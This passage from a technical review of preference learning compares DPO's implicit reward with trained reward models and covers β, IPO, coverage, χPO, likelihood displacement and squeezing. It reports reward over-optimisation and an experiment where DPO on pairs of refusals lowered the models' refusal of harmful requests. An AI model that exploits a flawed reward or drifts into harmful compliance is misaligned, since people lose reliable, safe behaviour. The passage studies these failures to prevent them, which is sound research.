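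Preference data can't confirm even this division, because labellers compare whole summaries rather than individual words. Moving half a point of reward from the second word of both B and C to the first would leave every total the same. More generally, we can add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is zero for finished text. Over a whole response the additions sum to minus the value of $\Phi$ at the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt, so the preferences between whole responses and the optimal policy don't change. DPO settles on one division only because the token probabilities must sum to 1 at every step.

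There is little evidence that the shares nonetheless pick out sensible tokens. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The shares changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but it is an illustration with planted errors, and they called for a large-scale study.

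The implicit reward can also be tested through search. If a DPO model's token probabilities already include the value of what comes next, searching for a high-probability response should be equivalent to searching for a high-reward one. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, as one would expect from over-optimising a flawed reward.

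In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked how stable the shares were across 15 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained on 2,000 examples. The tokens with the largest shares, positive or negative, early in training overlapped by 56% with those late in training. For the top fifth of tokens, a random choice would give 20%. The ranking of tokens also grew more similar to the final ranking, which Zhao and colleagues read as gradual stabilisation. But any ranking must match the final one at the final checkpoint, so the growing similarity alone doesn't show that the shares had settled, let alone that they had settled on the right tokens. The shares fluctuated most where the reference model's next-token predictions were uncertain.

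Se-DPO uses the shares to give some tokens more weight in the DPO loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, won 50.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with these weights and 40.8% with plain DPO. With weights fixed early in training, it won only 41.2%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the model's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The shares seem to contain usable information, at least once training is well under way, but nobody has explained why using it lowered the MT-Bench score.

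The shares can also be useful even if they aren't the only correct way to divide the reward. Reinforcement learning on long mathematical solutions can benefit from feedback on each step, but labelling steps by hand is expensive. Adding up the shares of the tokens in a step gives a score without any step labels. The 2025 method PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) trains an implicit reward on whether final answers are correct and uses the token shares as rewards along the way. Moving reward between tokens as described above doesn't change the optimal policy, so if the totals are right, the division affects how quickly the model learns but not what it should learn.

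### Judging unseen responses

A trained reward model and an implicit reward can share the same starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. The trained reward model's final layer computes the score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, a long list of numbers that tends to reflect the response's meaning. The usual test is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, which would be 50% for random guessing.

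*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with a trained reward model. Each was trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The experiments used three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two performed about equally well, with the trained reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the trained reward model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

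Data from another source can differ in many ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test, they switched from Reddit posts to news articles but kept the same labellers. In another, they kept the prompts but took the responses from a different model. The trained reward model did better than the implicit reward in both tests.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat and, in a separate experiment, on mathematics. To change the wording for the chat models, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For the mathematics models, they used a second mathematics dataset as the change of wording.

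| Training data | Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

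The two papers disagree about held-out chat data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap and Razin and colleagues found one of more than ten points. They used different models and training settings, and the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Their results on unfamiliar data are easier to reconcile. Lin and colleagues tested chat, summaries and question answering, but not code or reasoning, where the implicit reward beat the trained reward model by ten points in Razin and colleagues' later experiments. Razin and colleagues don't explain that advantage, and it didn't appear when they trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, where both methods were close to chance.

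### Why wording matters so much

Razin and colleagues show that a model's implicit reward can favour correct answers even if the model almost never produces them. This means the gap can't be explained in general by the popular idea that the implicit reward has a harder job because its model must produce good answers, while a trained reward model only has to recognise them. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, so a correct answer can score well and still be very unlikely. Suppose the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, and we want correct answers to score 1 point above incorrect ones. With β = 0.1, making correct answers about 22,000 times as probable is enough, and the model would still produce one only about once in 45 million attempts.

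An implicit reward can recognize correct answers even when its language model fails to produce them. One experiment tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. On new networks, the implicit reward told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the trained reward model, even though the language model behind the implicit reward never produced a valid route.

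Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in a response. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 40% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, and training on a pair that favours "Yes" raises the probability of "Yes" to 60%. If the other openings shrink in proportion, "Sure" falls to 13% and its log-ratio to −0.41, although the two words mean the same. In a trained reward model, words don't compete for probability. An update raises the score of any response whose internal representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, so the score of "Sure" is likely to rise too.

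Razin and colleagues study a simplified case where responses are one token long and training changes only the network's last layer. They prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The trained reward model can do better if the network's internal representations separate good responses from bad. Real training changes the whole network, which could weaken this effect, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

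In the most striking experiment, both kinds of reward were trained to prefer agreement, using four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree. Both were perfect on the original wording, even for new statements. On paraphrases, the trained reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. It preferred paraphrased disagreement to paraphrased agreement, whereas a simple failure to generalise would have given about 50%. Training on only eight responses makes memorisation more likely, and the larger experiments show a milder version of the problem.

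The reference model doesn't cause the gap, which remained when Razin and colleagues removed that model from the score. The gap also remained when they made the trained reward model use the representations of intermediate tokens, as the implicit reward does.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair alike and still lead to different policies, because the KL-regularised objective depends on those gaps. Doubling the rewards in the three-response example keeps the ranking the same but raises the best response's probability under the optimal policy from 53% to 80%.

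### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy can take any form. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the policy or the reward model is limited in what it can represent. They measured success by the RLHF objective with the true reward, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

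| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the second row, RLHF still looks for the policy with the highest objective among those the network can express. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best fits the recorded preferences, which can be a worse policy. For example, in the counterexample from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO lowered the probability of the best of three responses when nearly all the comparisons were between the other two. With the same network and true rewards, DPO would have raised that probability if most comparisons had been between the best response and the middle one. A developer who doesn't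 control which pairs people compare can't predict the direction of such an error.

AuxDPO tries to correct this misspecification by giving each training response an extra adjustable number, which is added to its implicit reward. A penalty steers these numbers towards the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express and that wouldn't change the RLHF solution, at least for small movements from the reference model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 25.4% right before training on general preference data, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Two other variants of DPO without the extra numbers reached 31.7% and 32.6%, so misspecification may not account for all of AuxDPO's gain.

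Shi and colleagues think the case in the second row of the table is more common in practice than the one in the third. A simple reward can have a complicated optimal policy, because each token's probability must reflect the value of everything that might follow. In the example above, the first word's share of 0.50 depended on how often the reference model would go on to write B or C, which a trained reward model doesn't need to learn.

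The difference also affects how much data each method needs, even when both networks are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which the first token has $d$ measurable features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy grows like $k \log d$ for reward learning and like $d$ for DPO. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly 92 against 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. They designed this artificial task to expose the gap, but in their experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a trained reward model also pulled ahead of DPO as the data shrank.

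### Using both in practice

These results fit the published comparisons in which RLHF has tended to beat DPO. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when it used large batches, a normalised training signal and a reference model that slowly followed the policy. This setup is more complex than DPO, which needs none of those three features.

Developers can use both. The Olmo 3 team ran DPO first, so the model had already learned from fixed preference pairs when the team began reinforcement learning, which takes more compute.

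Trained reward models are also used to label preference data for DPO. Zhao and colleagues had each model write five responses to a prompt, ranked them with a trained reward model, and used the best and worst as a preference pair. This produced about 60,000 pairs per model without new human judgments. The implicit reward could in principle label the responses without a separate reward model, but Lin and colleagues found its labels less effective. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, then ran two more rounds on its own newly labelled responses. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the first DPO run. Those two rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from a trained reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

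## How closely does the DPO loss hold a model to its reference?

The RLHF objective includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the DPO loss does not. The reference model enters the DPO loss only through the margin, and the margin stops growing only where labellers disagree. How close the policy stays therefore depends on β, the labels and which responses people compared.

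### What β controls

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies a reward gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and the DPO loss on this pair is lowest when the margin is also 2.2. Since the margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, that difference must be

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} = \frac{2.2}{\beta}$$

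With β = 1, the difference is 2.2, so the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's is nine times what it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the difference is 22 and the ratio is about 3.5 billion times what it was.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The labels fix the margin, and β multiplies the log-ratios that make up that margin, so a larger β means the policy reaches it with a smaller change.

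The loss moves the policy even when the reference model already gives answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to the two answers above, exactly matching the labels. With β = 1, DPO multiplies their ratio of 9 by another 9, which raises the preferred answer's probability to 98.8%.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for DPO and a broad family of related losses. Suppose the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions about the data, minimising one of these losses cannot bring the policy closer to the ideal on the poor prompts without moving it away from the ideal on the good ones. The losses apply the same β to every prompt, and for almost any set of labels, moving the policy away from the reference model can reduce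 them further. The exact RLHF solution also reaches 98.8% in the example, so DPO inherits this behaviour from its objective. Still, a developer cannot choose a β that corrects bad answers and leaves good ones unchanged.

### Unanimous labels

When all labellers agree, the required reward gap is the logarithm of 1/0, which is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

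People rarely agree completely, but datasets often show perfect agreement because each pair has only a few labels. If 80% of people would prefer one answer and we ask three of them, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. If we ask only one person, the label is unanimous by definition. A network that gives similar outputs for similar pairs may still learn about the disagreement from conflicting labels on those pairs, but a flexible enough network can fit each label separately.

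In theory, RLHF has the same infinite reward gap. In practice, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and outputs finite rewards. The KL penalty can then balance those rewards. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Real training runs stop after a finite number of updates, so the gap never becomes infinite. But how far the policy moves from the reference then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

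Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a loss with a finite target, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). In place of the Bradley–Terry reward, they use the probability that a response beats another one drawn at random from the distribution that produced the data. This reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty stays effective however lopsided the labels are. The same kind of derivation as for DPO then gives a squared loss:

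$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

(The original paper writes τ for β.) For a unanimous pair, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by exactly 1/(2β), and it rises if they differ by more. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers the first answer, each label pulls towards plus or minus 1/(2β), and the best difference is the average, $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With β = 0.1, the two losses have these targets for a single pair:

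| Share preferring the first answer | Log-ratio difference under DPO | Log-ratio difference under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

Raising agreement from 90% to 100% barely changes the IPO target. The table also shows that a given β means different things in the two methods, so a developer who switches from DPO to IPO should not expect to keep the same β.

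Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three possible responses, a, b and c, with one recorded preference for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β increased. They left experiments with language models to future work. Like DPO, IPO depends only on responses in the dataset, so its finite target doesn't limit how the probabilities of other responses change.

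### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and labellers have only ever compared A with B. They prefer A 90% of the time, and β is 1. Here are two policies that fit their choices:

| | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.500 | 0.899 | 0.090 |
| Probability of B | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Probability of C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
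| Reverse KL from the reference | 0 | 0.37 | 5.9 |

Both policies make A nine times as probable as B, so they have the same DPO loss, which is essentially the lowest possible. Yet Q gives response C 90% of the time, whereas the reference model gave it once in a thousand. Q is the optimal RLHF policy only if C's reward is about 8.5 higher than A's, but no labeller has judged C. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already noted that infinitely many policies can minimise a preference loss when the data leave out a response, and they gave a similar example in an appendix.

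In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into a theorem about coverage, or how well the data represent the responses a policy might produce. *Global coverage* holds if, for some fixed number C, no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. They prove that DPO needs this condition. If it fails, then for any error, however small, some policy has an implicit reward that is accurate to within that error on the reference model's responses but scores minus infinity on the RLHF objective.

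The proof also uses three responses, but the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero. The optimal policy gives C zero as well. Lowering that policy's implicit rewards for A and B by a tiny amount makes their probabilities sum to slightly less than 1, and the remainder has to go to C. Because C is impossible under the reference model, giving it any probability makes the reverse KL infinite and ruins the score. A similar argument works for IPO.

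Language models don't output exact zeros, so in practice the KL is finite, as it is for Q. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists among the good fits. Training starts from the reference model, which makes some of those fits much easier to reach than others. If the three responses had separate adjustable scores, each DPO update would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. Training would end near P, with probabilities of about 0.900, 0.100 and 0.0006. To reach something like Q, the updates for A and B must also raise C's score relative to both, which can happen in a network because the same weights determine all three scores.

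RLHF has a stronger guarantee because it measures the divergence on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The reference model has no penalty, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference, which is at most $2R'$. The bound is often loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL of up to 20. Song and colleagues also note that even a moderate KL allows a very large increase in the probability of an individual response, so a finite bound does not guarantee good performance.

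They tested a compromise called Hybrid Preference Optimization. It uses the DPO loss on the recorded pairs but also samples responses from the policy during training and adds a reverse-KL penalty computed from those samples. The samples need no labels, so the method still avoids a reward model, though it gives up DPO's advantage of never generating text during training. On the Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

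| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The explicit penalty reduced the divergence by 29–40% and improved the summaries. Much of DPO's movement away from the reference was therefore unnecessary for this task. The hybrid method also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the data. In a separate experiment on general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before preference training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after the hybrid method. Both methods raised its win rate on AlpacaEval.

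### A stronger penalty than KL

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score under an imperfect reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can be wrong about responses outside the data. A good fit can hide such an error, as with policy Q. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, even in theory.

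They measure how poorly the data cover a policy with the coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This coefficient is the average factor by which the policy has raised the probability of its own responses, 1.6 for policy P and 810 for policy Q. KL averages the logarithm of the same factor, so the difference looks much smaller, 0.37 against 5.9. The number of comparisons DPO needs to match a good policy depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies the network could represent, so one badly covered policy can spoil the guarantee. Ideally, that number would depend on the good policy's own coefficient.

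Huang and colleagues propose a variant called χPO, which adds a penalty based on $C^\pi$ (equivalent to a measure called the χ²-divergence) to the KL penalty. The change to DPO takes one line of code. Wherever DPO has the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and it also clips the resulting margin to a fixed range. For small ratios the logarithm dominates, and the method behaves like DPO. For large ratios the extra $z$ dominates, so a small increase in probability already produces a large increase in implicit reward, and the policy has less reason to move further. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under χPO can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $\exp(R/\beta)$ under the KL penalty alone. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

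Under either penalty, however, a response's probability can still fall by a factor of about $\exp(R/\beta)$. χPO should therefore be better at preventing strange new outputs than at preserving answers the original model gave.

χPO's guarantee also depends on an assumption about responses outside the data. The χPO loss still contains only compared responses, so other policies that favour C can achieve a low loss. The proof assumes a bound on the differences between the implicit rewards of all responses, and the guarantee weakens as the bound grows. With β = 1, C's implicit reward for policy Q exceeds A's by about 908 under χPO but only 8.5 under DPO, so the same bound would exclude Q much more easily under χPO. Huang and colleagues suggest enforcing the bound by clipping. They also say it is unclear how to find the best β from the data, although a more conservative choice still gives a guarantee,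 just a somewhat weaker one.

### When preferred responses lose probability

Policy Q reduced the probability of A from 50% to 9%, although labellers preferred A. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. That difference is 10 when the log-ratios are +5 and −5, and also when they are −5 and −15. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, even though the preferred response's probability is multiplied by about 150 in the first and divided by about 150 in the second.

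DPO training can reduce the preference loss while making preferred responses less probable on average. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. It happens often, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses.

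Whether displacement does any harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt, repeating the experiment with ten different prompts. The table shows how far the preferred answer's average probability fell at its lowest point.

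| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |

In the first row, the model still agrees with the statement but spells its answer differently, which is harmless. In the third row, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results with models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning and with IPO, so IPO's finite target doesn't prevent the problem.

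A simplified network shows how this can happen. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, and it scores each possible next token by comparing that list with the token's own list. Suppose each list has only one number, which measures agreement, and the tokens' numbers are +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". A token's score is its number multiplied by the text's number, plus a fixed amount for that token, and training changes only the text's number. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training must increase the text's number, because −2 is greater than −3. That increase lowers the scores of both negative answers and raises the score of "Yes".

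Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes". If training makes "No" nine times as probable relative to "Never" as before, the DPO loss improves as intended, even though "Yes" rises to 99.7% and "No" falls to 0.3%. This happens because what the two negative answers have in common cancels out when they are compared, and the remaining difference points towards "Yes". This example uses one number where real models use thousands, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same kind of geometry determines which tokens gain.

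The same mechanism can also help. Song and colleagues consider three responses where the second has features halfway between those of the first and the third, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. Suppose labellers prefer the second to the first 90% of the time, and nobody has compared the third. With β = 1, training that follows these features raises the third response's probability to 89% and lowers the second's to 10%. If the true reward keeps rising along the same line, the third response is the best, and the model has found a better answer than any in its data. In the "No" and "Never" example, this extrapolation gives the opposite of what labellers wanted.

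For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). They add up the network's internal lists of numbers over all the tokens of each response, giving a total $h_w$ for the preferred response and $h_l$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two totals, which is large when they point in similar directions. The second term subtracts the inner product of the preferred total with itself. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, choosing sets with different CHES scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into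 the other did not predict this loss. CHES scores also tend to be higher when the rejected response is longer.

### Training towards refusal

In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct safer. Both models already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request in a set, and an automated judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a separate reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

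Refusal rates on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training included nothing about helpfulness that might have made the models comply more.

The likely cause is that for more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Preferring one refusal to another resembles preferring "No" to "Never". Training lowered the probability of both refusals, and some of that probability went to harmful answers. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped both times.

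Razin and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. DPO then raised the refusal rates above their original level. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that the rates dropped again. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores, so the filter mostly selected the comparisons that taught the intended behavior. A developer could approximate this filter by removing pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply.

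### Where the probability goes

Similar responses are one cause of displacement. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another, the *squeezing effect*, which occurs when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response.

A gradient step that lowers one token's probability also raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4.9% and 0.1%, and training lowers the last one. A step of size 1 raises the first token to 88.7% and lowers the second to 8.7% and the third to 2.6%. The last token had at most 0.1% to lose, so almost all of the first token's increase came from the second and third.

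When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the DPO update for the preferred token cancels this side effect. The experiment with "No" and "Never" met that condition, so squeezing cannot explain its result. Longer responses soon diverge, so the model predicts their later tokens in different contexts, and the effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than the simple case their proof covers.

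They looked for squeezing in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and several other kinds of text. None of these gained probability. They also tracked the most probable token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

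After DPO, the model gave even more probability to the outputs that were already most likely, even if labellers had never endorsed them. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. The effect was stronger when supervised fine-tuning before DPO had lasted longer.

Their counter-intuitive remedy was to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running ordinary DPO. The rejected responses were then no longer improbable when DPO pushed them down, so less probability moved to the most likely tokens. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on preferred responses, winning 47% of comparisons according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six, it won 67% and 54%, so the advantage depends on the judge and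 on when training stops.

Later work supports the idea that easy rejections contribute to squeezing. In models that handle both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to rejected answers that the model already separates from the preferred ones. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often still too much to prevent the damage. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. It recommends an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

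### Adding a term for the preferred response

A more direct remedy is to add supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The coefficient α sets the strength of the added term. Unlike the margin, this term depends on the preferred response's own probability. If A is the preferred response, $-\log \pi(A)$ is 0.11 for policy P and 2.41 for policy Q, so the combined loss is lower for P. Several groups proposed terms of this kind in 2024, one of them in a method called DPO-Positive.

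In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised the rates further, possibly because the term rewards the preferred response even when neither response is good. If both responses to a harmful request comply with it, the term makes the model more likely to comply.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares its own method, MixDPO, with DPO-Positive and with DPO plus a likelihood term, using Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback data. MixDPO consistently did better on measures of alignment. It keeps the difficult pairs that a filter would remove but introduces them through a curriculum, a planned order of training examples. This conflicts with the success of filtering in the refusal experiment, where a pair of similar refusals teaches a model little about when to refuse. In general chat, a pair of similar answers may still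 contain a useful distinction.

A related version of the added term uses responses from the reference model and penalises the forward KL. Some theoretical papers prove that this term protects against over-optimisation, but only if the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its policies. The set of policies that a fixed language model architecture can represent is not convex, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. The term can still help against displacement, but it is not a general solution to poor coverage.

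### Does it help to train on the model's own responses?

*On-policy* pairs consist of responses that the model being trained has generated. Fixed datasets usually contain responses from people or other models, to which the model may assign low probability. Ren and Sutherland argue that on-policy pairs should reduce squeezing, because the model's own rejected responses are likely to have a reasonably high probability before DPO pushes them down. They cite earlier studies in which on-policy versions of DPO often performed better, but their main experiments test the extra fine-tuning described above instead.

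The refusal experiment shows that on-policy pairs can also make displacement worse. The models that lost so many of their refusals had trained on their own responses. When Razin and colleagues instead used responses from a varied set of other models, with human labels, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates did not fall. That comparison changed both the source of the responses and the labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. But two samples from a model that usually refuses will usually both be refusals, and pairs of similar responses cause displacement.

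*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants, and linked it to preference pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that generates new responses at every iteration. It derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update, which would be unnecessary if new responses alone prevented harmful updates.

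On-policy sampling helps avoid improbable rejected responses, but it doesn't ensure that the two responses in a pair differ in the behavior being trained. A developer can sample more than two responses and pair ones that clearly differ, such as a refusal and a harmful answer. If the model almost always refuses a request, this may take many samples, and it may be easier to get a harmful answer from another model. That answer would probably be unlikely under the model in training, which would recreate the conditions for squeezing.

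## Is ordinary supervised fine-tuning already learning an implicit reward?

DPO usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that both stages learn an implicit reward of the same form, but that SFT loses the KL penalty. Their derivation arrives at the SFT loss, but the penalty drops out because one step ignores a limit on the reward. It is still true in a weak sense that SFT learns an implicit reward, because any model is the best policy for its own implicit reward.

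### From matching examples to the SFT loss

Suppose the training examples are samples from an expert's distribution over responses, $\pi_E$. We want a policy close to the expert's that also stays near the reference model:

$$\min_\pi \; D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D_f$ is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. Wang and colleagues adapted this approach from *IQ-Learn*, a method for imitating demonstrations in games and simulated robotics. IQ-Learn includes a term that encourages randomness, which they replaced with the KL penalty to preserve what the base model has already learned. They work with distributions over the text so far and the next token, but working with whole responses gives the same loss with simpler algebra.

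The first step rewrites the divergence as a search for a score $r$ that separates the expert's responses from the policy's:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) = \max_r \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[f^*(-r(x,y))\big] \Big\}$$

The function $f^*$, called the convex conjugate, depends on the divergence we choose. The best $r$ is high on responses that the expert gives more often than the policy does, so it behaves like a reward.

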